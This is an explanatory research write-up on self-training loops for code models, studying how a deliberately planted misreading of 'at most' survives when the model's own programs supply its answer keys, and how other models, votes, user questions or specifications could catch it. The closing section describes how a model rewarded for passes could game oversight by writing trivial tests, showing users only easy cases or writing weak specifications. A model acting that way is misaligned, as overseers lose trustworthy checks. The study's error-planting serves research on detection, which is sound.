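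Researchers often call a self-training loop "grounded" if its answer keys come from running code, and for some errors that description is fair. Before any planting, Qwen3-4B-Base usually predicted that Python's `round(54.5)` would give 55, but Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number and gives 54. The model made this sort of mistake on about 61% of attempts at the relevant test questions. After three rounds of training with keys from execution, the rate was 4% in each of two runs.

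Running the program works here because the question is what Python does. In the price task, running the model's program shows that it returns 1 for [3, 7, 12], but not whether the shop wanted 2, because the program contains only the model's interpretation of the request. Using that output as the answer key is anchoring on the code, and Charoosaei and colleagues note that established test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop do the same.

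Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, imagine a person who can learn only from a Python interpreter. That person might master every detail of Python but would not learn what else real codebases contain. The interpreter also could not teach them what a customer means by "at most", because that is not a fact about Python.

This qualifies an argument by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They expect rewards from outside the model, such as the results of running code, to avoid the limits of rewards based on the model's confidence or self-consistency. But when the model writes the program that supplies the answer key, the key depends on the model's own reading of the task, even though an outside interpreter runs the program.

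### Keys with and without the misreading

Chauhan and colleagues compared two sources of answer keys, the model's own program and a program written from the same specification by a "clean copy" of the model saved before the misreading was planted. A control group trained on other topics and saw no "at most" tasks.

The table gives the share of right answers to test questions where the list contains the limit, so that the two readings differ.

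| Run | Before training | Own program's key, after 3 rounds | Clean copy's key, after 3 rounds | Control, after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 2% |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 28% | 2% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 23% | 4% |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 29% | 4% |

The researchers audited 1,302 "at most" tasks from three rounds, and on every one the model's own program produced output that matched the misreading. They admit that this was close to guaranteed, because planting the misreading had taught the model to write programs with `<`. The result confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often a model's natural misreadings get into its code.

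When the model trained on its own keys, the share of misread answers rose from 75% to 83% and 88% in the weakly planted runs. In the strongly planted runs, the share fell from about 92% to 81%, but other wrong answers replaced the misread ones. The share fell similarly in the weakly planted control runs with no gain in right answers, so an evaluator who counted only misread answers would have wrongly reported progress.

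The clean copy's keys were right on 88–94% of the tasks audited. Its program crashed on the rest because it treated each number as an object with a price. These crashes did little harm, since no attempt at the task matched an error message.

With these keys, progress tended to lead to more progress. In the most successful run, the number of "at most" tasks that passed the filter rose from 9 to 38, 76 and then 114 per round as the model answered correctly more often. After six rounds, it answered 88% of the questions correctly. The other strongly planted run never got more than 25 tasks through the filter in a round, and reached only 28% after three rounds. With so few runs, we can't say what a typical correction looks like.

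### When the model almost never gives the right answer

For the misreading of "the k-th smallest", the keys were mostly right, but the model almost never produced the right answer. In the first round with strong planting, the clean copy's key was right on 395 of 428 tasks. Yet over six rounds of one run, only 73 of these tasks passed the filter, and the share of misread answers fell from 100% to 96%.

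In another run, the share of misread answers had fallen to 90% after the model had trained on only eight of these tasks, two of which had the misread answer in their answer key. The share then suddenly dropped to 61%, and about a third of the answers were right. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why. Counting the tasks that meet the conditions can show where a direct correction is blocked, but it didn't predict when the model would change.

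One way around the block is to give the model hints during training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning, where many problems go unsolved for long stretches even though the model makes eight attempts at every step. The paper therefore adds hints to the prompt while leaving the reward unchanged. In the price task, a hint that a price of exactly 7 counts would probably produce some right answers.

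However, a model trained with hints may learn to do the hinted task instead of the original one. For example, it might count the 7 only when told to. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) tries to correct this mismatch. Whoever writes the hint must also already know the right reading. Chauhan and colleagues suggest hints for firmly held errors but did not try them.

### New errors on nearby cases

Once a model stops leaving out 7 when it counts prices that are at most 7, it may start to count higher prices too. In the list [3, 8, 12], only one price is at most 7. The misreader gets this right because the list contains no 7. After training with the clean copy's keys, the model increasingly counted the 8 as well and answered 2. One of its solutions stated that "the prices at most 16 are 4, 5, 9, 6, 13, 9, and 17".

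Chauhan and colleagues included 50 test questions in which the limit is not in the list. This table shows how often the model's answers to those questions were too high.

| Run with the clean copy's key | Before training | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 7% | 38% |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 6% | 24% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 1% | 24% |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 1% | 18% |

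In the six-round run, the figure reached 46%. When the researchers took that model's single most likely answer to each of the 50 questions, the number correct fell from 37 to 23. A test set with only lists containing the limit would have shown nearly complete success.

After three rounds of the same run, the model overcounted on 78% of attempts when the next larger price was one above the limit, and on 31% when it was two above. It never overcounted when every price was below the limit, so it hadn't simply learned to add 1.

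The training tasks may explain this. Only 4 of the 10,924 "at most" tasks written in these runs had a list that didn't include the limit, so in nearly every correction the model had to count one more kind of price. Those corrections fit both "count everything up to the limit" and "count up to the nearest price at or above the limit".

Faulty reasoning in the selected solutions may also have contributed, because the loop checks only the final answer. A solution can get the correct answer of 2 for [3, 7, 12] by counting the 3 and the 12. Of 840 solutions in the training data that the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a price above the limit and still matched the key, while 29% began by stating the misreading. The planting may have contributed too, since all of its "at most" examples had the limit in the list. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

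Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found related behaviour when they taught algebra mistakes to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A model that learned one mistake, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, also made errors on problems where the mistake didn't apply. Mixing in correct examples largely prevented this, even when they made up only 25% of the data. The models didn't learn the mistakes from final answers alone and needed to see the steps. This makes it more plausible that faulty steps in the selected solutions matter. But Liu and colleagues were teaching errors, so their results don't show that nearby cases would make a correction accurate.

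Some corrections to Python mistakes also came with new errors. Python gives a remainder of 0 for `-90 % 9`, but some trained models answered 9. This evidence is weaker because the error also became more common in one control run that never trained on the relevant cases. Correcting a closely related mistake about whole-number division did not come with this error.

### Asking the model for the missing cases

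The obvious remedy is to train on lists without the limit. Chauhan and colleagues tried to get them by asking the strongly planted model for tasks whose lists left out the limit. The limit was in the list in all 2,061 tasks that they could check.

The model often put the request into the specification instead. Some specifications assumed that no value equalled the limit, although one value in the list did. Others added a rule such as "the cap value itself does not count". Under that rule, the correct answer for [3, 7, 12] is 1, so even the clean copy's program gives 1.

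This misled the researchers during training. They assumed that the limit must be absent if the two programs agreed, so one run trained on dozens of these tasks per round as if they were the missing cases. The tasks actually rewarded the model for leaving out the limit. The two runs with the extra requests reached 14% and 10% right answers after three rounds, correcting the misreading more slowly than the other runs in which it was strongly planted. Neither run tested whether real examples of the missing cases would help. Checking the lists with a short script would have caught the problem.

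When the researchers gave the clean copy the same requests, it left out the limit in only 27% of its checkable tasks, compared with 53% when the request didn't mention leaving it out. The planted model never left it out. The clean copy also added assumptions and exceptions to its specifications, so the planting explains why the planted model always kept the limit, but not why it rewrote the request.

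### Larger models and full reinforcement learning

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on a larger model. The clean copy is also an optimistic example of a separate key-writer, because the researchers knew that it lacked the planted "at most" misreading. Nobody had taught it to misread "the k-th smallest", but it still made the same mistake as the planted model on 5% to 34% of tasks, depending on the run and round.

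Full reinforcement learning with GRPO might correct a misreading faster, because it also discourages solutions that don't match the key, while Chauhan and colleagues' loop only imitates those that do. If one of eight attempts at the price task matches a key of 2, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The model still has to give the right answer at least once, and if the key were 1, GRPO would discourage that answer.

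*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with GRPO, using the same 4-billion-parameter model. The model wrote Python programs and learned to predict their output. When the researchers admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without this filter, accuracy fell to almost zero, whichever reward they used. But the price function with `p < 7` would pass the filter, because it runs and gives the same output every time.

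Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers is no better at removing a misreading. He et al. show that if training fully optimises a reward for giving the majority answer, it multiplies the odds of that answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 10, a model that answers 1 for [3, 7, 12] 92% of the time would do so 99% of the time after training. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding its confidence, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. Training on majority answers also eventually failed in two 8-billion-parameter models.

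Rewarding answers that match the majority can work surprisingly well when mistakes are scattered. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards, describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong attempts disagreed with the wrong majority, so they correctly received no reward. A shared misreading removes this protection because the wrong attempts agree with each other. A majority vote over the strongly planted model's answers to the "at most" questions would reward the misread answers and penalise the right ones, so only about 6% of the rewards would be correct.

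Larger models can sometimes do nearly as well when trained on their own labels as on true ones. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model reached at most 44.8% with its own labels and 53.3% with true labels. A 12-billion-parameter model that revised its answers after its own feedback reached 52.8% with its own labels and 53.6% with true labels. Better reasoning can expose a mistake in a logic puzzle, because the answer follows from the stated rules. But a model that takes "at most" to mean "below" could reason correctly from that misreading and still get the wrong count.

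Wei and colleagues avoid relying on the model's reading by starting from real software. Their agent, built on Meta's Code World Model, removes code from a project or undoes past changes, then learns to repair the damage. The original project determines what counts as a successful repair, and the agent receives the requirement as tests instead of a written description. Training raised the share of issues it solved by 10.4 percentage points on one standard benchmark and 7.8 on another, although those issues were written in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues attribute the gains to learning to write code that passes tests. The training never checked how the agent interpreted a written request, so the gains are not evidence that it corrected any misreadings.

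## What gives the tests a second reading of the requirement?

When a model has misread a requirement, the correct expected result has to come from another source. Most teams don't have a clean copy like the one Chauhan and colleagues used, but they can use a different model, compare several attempts by the same model, or ask the person who wants the code.

### A different model

Two models from different companies might make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

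| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | If models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect even models with nothing in common to agree more often than in the last column. That doesn't help a tester much, because a mistake shared by two readers hides a fault whatever the reason they made it.

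Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, but on Helm the difference was only about 2 percentage points after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

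These figures don't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the second model would repeat 30% of the first model's mistakes. On another 20% it would give a different wrong answer, which would at least make a test fail.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

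similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would both be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong option 0.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Unrelated mistakes give 0 and complete agreement gives 1. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.)

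Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of about the same accuracy from other developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

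Results for code are more encouraging about mixing models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, then compared which tests the faulty programs failed. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share 1.6 failures on average (4 × 4 ÷ 10). About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

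Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes among three programs. When all three came from one model, the vote achieved 27% of the improvement possible if their failures had been unrelated. Groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Mixing prompts instead of models made little difference. But the most reliable pair of models, at 97%, did no better than the best model alone, at 98%.

In this study, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. This seems to contradict the multiple-choice results, but the studies measure different things, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the stronger models avoid simple errors that many weaker models make. The researchers also chose problems with precise specifications, so their results are better evidence about hard problems than about misread requests.

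The same is mostly true of Ron and colleagues' repeat of the missile experiment, which varied the agent, the model and the programming language. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs worked out the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This fault appeared in programs from several companies' agents and in all three languages. Ambiguous wording explained a smaller group of failures.

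They also simulated a vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several programs shared.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* tested a second model as a tester. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them. A second copy of Claude, in a fresh context, then wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. GPT-5.5 did the same. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services and repeated the experiment five times, which gave each set of tests 230 chances to catch a fault. After the researchers corrected a bug in how they ran the tests, the results were:

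| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught, out of 230 |
|---|---|
| Claude, as the builder | 196 |
| Claude, in a fresh context | 221 |
| GPT-5.5, in a fresh context | 200 |

The fresh copy of Claude did better than the builder, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, added little. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may be worse at this kind of testing. More importantly, the builder never misread the specification and its programs were correct every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have corrected a misreading.

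Claude's second set of tests also had drawbacks. It used about 126,000 tokens per service. Fewer than 1% of the tests contradicted the reference solution, but a rule that blocked any program with a failing test would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs until somebody worked out that the tests were wrong.

### Agreement among several attempts

A team with only one model can run it many times and look for the answer that comes up most. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each of 164 short Python problems, and ran every program on every test. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into a group and scores the group:

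score = number of programs × number of tests they pass

It then picks a program from the group with the highest score. This raised the success rate of one of OpenAI's early coding models from 47.0% to 65.8%. The models are long out of date, but newer methods, including the ZeroCoder reward described earlier, still use the idea.

CodeT assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples, and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. In one problem, a function had to check whether every number in a list was below a threshold. Sixty-one programs handled the boundary correctly and passed 218 tests, for a score of 61 × 218 = 13,298. Thirty programs also accepted numbers equal to the threshold. They passed 226 tests but scored only 30 × 226 = 6,780. The correct reading scored higher because more programs shared it.

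In another problem, the sorting order depended on the sum of the first and last values in a list. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three programs added the correct values and passed 158. Each group's score was the number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they passed, so the incorrect group ranked higher, with 552 to 474. With one model, Chen and colleagues found 53 problems for which a correct program existed but wasn't ranked first. They attribute about 20% of these to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

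The price example shows how a common misreading prevails over the correct reading. Suppose a model misreads "at most 7" as "below 7" in seven of every ten attempts, whether it is writing programs or tests. It writes ten programs and twenty tests, and half of the tests have a 7 in the list.

| Programs that | Number | Tests passed without a 7 | Tests passed with a 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
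| Leave out the 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 119 |
| Count the 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 39 |

If the seven faulty programs were instead all wrong in different ways, each would form its own group and score at most 20, so the three correct programs would win with 39.

Agreement can also mislead a team that uses it to check the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* runs generated tests against several generated programs and discards the tests found invalid by this comparison. In the price example, this method would probably discard the three tests with the right count for a list with a 7.

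*ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to improve on counting votes. It runs several programs on about 1,000 random inputs and uses a statistical model to estimate how reliable each program is from the pattern of matching outputs. A program that often disagrees with the others for no consistent reason gets less weight. With GPT-5.2, this reduced the average number of times correct code received misleading feedback from 113 to 14.

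The statistical model can in principle favor a minority answer, but it assumes that the programs' errors are independent for any given input. In the price example, seven programs always leave out the 7 and three always count it. Both groups are consistent, so their outputs fit either reading equally well, and analyzing them can't show which one the shop meant.

### Asking the person who set the requirement

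When programs written for the same request disagree, asking the user a question can be more useful than taking a majority vote. In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) have a model write several programs for one request and run them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, ClarifyGPT treats the request as ambiguous. The model compares the programs, asks the user about the difference, and uses the answer to write a new program. In a study with ten participants, this raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of Python problems from 71% to 81%.

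Asking the shop when the programs disagree works in many cases where voting fails. If a model misreads "at most 7" in 70% of its attempts and writes five programs, a majority vote picks the misreading 84% of the time. But all five programs agree only 17% of the time, so the shop gets a question in the other 83%, as long as one of the inputs contains a 7.

The method fails when nearly every attempt contains the same misreading. A model that misreads the request 92% of the time, as one did when Chauhan and colleagues strongly planted a misreading, would make the same mistake in all five attempts 66% of the time. Mu and colleagues' check would classify the request as clear, and the shop would get no question.

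TiCoder shows the user examples instead of asking questions in words. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, have a model write candidate programs and tests, then ask the user whether a particular test is right. To get the most from each answer, they choose the test that splits the programs most evenly:

score = smaller group ÷ larger group

Here the groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. With seven programs that leave out the 7 and three that count it, a test that expects 1 for [3, 7, 12] scores 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. A test on [2, 6] scores 0 because every program gives the same answer. The shop therefore sees [3, 7, 12] and says that 1 is wrong, which eliminates all seven faulty programs.

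An earlier paper on TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), compared TiCoder with CodeT. TiCoder did better than CodeT after one answer from the user on one set of problems and after two on another. So one or two facts about what the user wants helped more than agreement among many programs and tests.

In the later study, 15 programmers used TiCoder to judge code that a model had written. Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder, reports in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that they judged the code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it. Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated users on a larger scale, and success rates rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five answers. But the simulated users took their answers from a reference solution and never made a mistake. A busy shopkeeper might approve "[3, 7, 12] gives 1"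 after only a glance. Asking the shopkeeper for the count before showing the model's answer would reduce this risk, for the same reason that Myers wanted testers to write down expected results in advance.

More recent work tries to get models to ask clarifying questions without an elaborate procedure. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) fine-tuned a coding model to do so when a request is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. It also assumes that the user answers correctly. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) points out that such studies mostly measure whether the final code improves, and show little about which ambiguities models notice.

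*Who Verifies the Builder?* offers some evidence from a specification in which the researchers deliberately left five points open. When Claude wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code, it asked in four of five runs whether "case-insensitive" applied to characters outside the basic English set. GPT-5.5 never asked, and neither did Claude when it had the code from the start. Reading the code may have settled the question by showing one possible answer. No model asked whether an administrator could read everyone's documents.

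Some agents try to fill gaps in a requirement without asking anybody. In *REAgent* (Kuang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches a project's code and rewrites a vague bug report as a detailed requirement. This method solved 17% more issues on average than other methods. In one case, the original report didn't name the encoding for a type of compressed file, and an agent guessed it wrongly. The rewritten requirement included the name.

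That works when the answer is in the project or is general knowledge. But what the shop intends for a price of exactly 7 may not be written down anywhere. Kuang and colleagues judge a rewritten requirement by whether a patch based on it passes tests, but the agent writes some of those tests from the same requirement. If the rewritten requirement is "below 7", the patch and those tests will agree.

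### Checking examples before anyone writes code

If a correct program already exists, the author can consult it instead of asking the person. Examplar, which Wrenn and Krishnamurthi introduced for programming students in 2019, lets students write examples of what a program should do and checks them against a correct implementation before the students write their own. A student who enters 1 as the answer for [3, 7, 12] learns immediately that this is wrong and can reread the assignment with no finished code to defend or copy from.

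Examplar can correct a misreading only if the student's examples reveal it. A student who enters only [2, 6] will see it accepted and go on to write `p < 7`. Examplar therefore also runs the examples against deliberately faulty implementations. If the examples don't expose the faults, the student knows to write more.

Writing a correct implementation is worth a teacher's time because a whole class will use it. A company that hires a programmer to write the code doesn't yet have a correct implementation. But the developers of a coding model often have reference solutions for their training tasks, so they could use them to check the model's examples in the same way before it starts on the code.

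### Why formal specifications don't remove the problem

A formal specification states what a program should do in a language precise enough for a computer to check. With suitable tools, a programmer can prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. This would catch the avoider's mistake, because the avoider knows that a price of 7 counts and would write `p <= 7` in the specification. The proof would then fail for code with `p < 7`.

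The misreader would write `p < 7` in both places, and the proof would succeed even though the specification didn't match what the shop wants. More generally, Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

A specification can also be too weak. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it did not require the result to include all the common elements.

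Lahiri suggests checking a specification against examples with known answers before anyone writes the code. The specification should accept the right output for each example and reject altered outputs. The misreader's specification would fail this check because it rejects the right answer of 2 for [3, 7, 12]. A specification that says only "the count is between zero and the length of the list" would also fail, because it accepts 0, 1 and 3 as well as 2. To catch the misreading, the check needs an example with a 7 and an answer from someone who knows what the shop meant. That person still has to check a formal specification, though it is shorter than the code.

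### If the second reader is rewarded for passes

Any of these measures could be used in a training loop or a company's release process, where somebody may want the code to pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* argues that a tester needs "incentive independence", meaning its goal must not depend on the builder's success.

Having a different model write the tests would lose most of its value if that model were rewarded for letting the first model's code pass. Even if it read "at most 7" correctly, it would learn to leave the 7 out of its tests, just as a model testing its own code would.

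CodeT's vote would also fail if the model learned to write only trivial tests, because every program would pass them all and end up in one group. With seven faulty price programs out of ten, a random pick from that group would be faulty 70% of the time. Comparing the programs' outputs on random inputs would work better, because it doesn't use expected results that the model could weaken. But if training also rewarded the programs for agreeing with each other, the useful disagreements could disappear.

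The shop has no reason to approve a wrong answer, but a model that chooses what to show the shop could avoid the difficult cases. If it were rewarded for each approval, it could learn to ask about [2, 6] and never about a list with a 7. TiCoder's rule for choosing tests wouldn't prevent this, since it can choose only from tests the model has written. A separate tool could generate the inputs instead, and the shop could supply the count wherever the programs disagree. The shop should also be asked about a few inputs at the boundaries named in the request, even when all the programs agree, because that is the only way to catch a misreading they all share.

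Like the generated tests described earlier, examples must also expose faulty implementations. Specifications need a similar safeguard, because a model rewarded for each successful proof could write specifications so weak that an empty list satisfies them. To prevent that, the reward would have to depend on whether the specifications reject wrong outputs as well as accept right ones, using examples that the model did not write.
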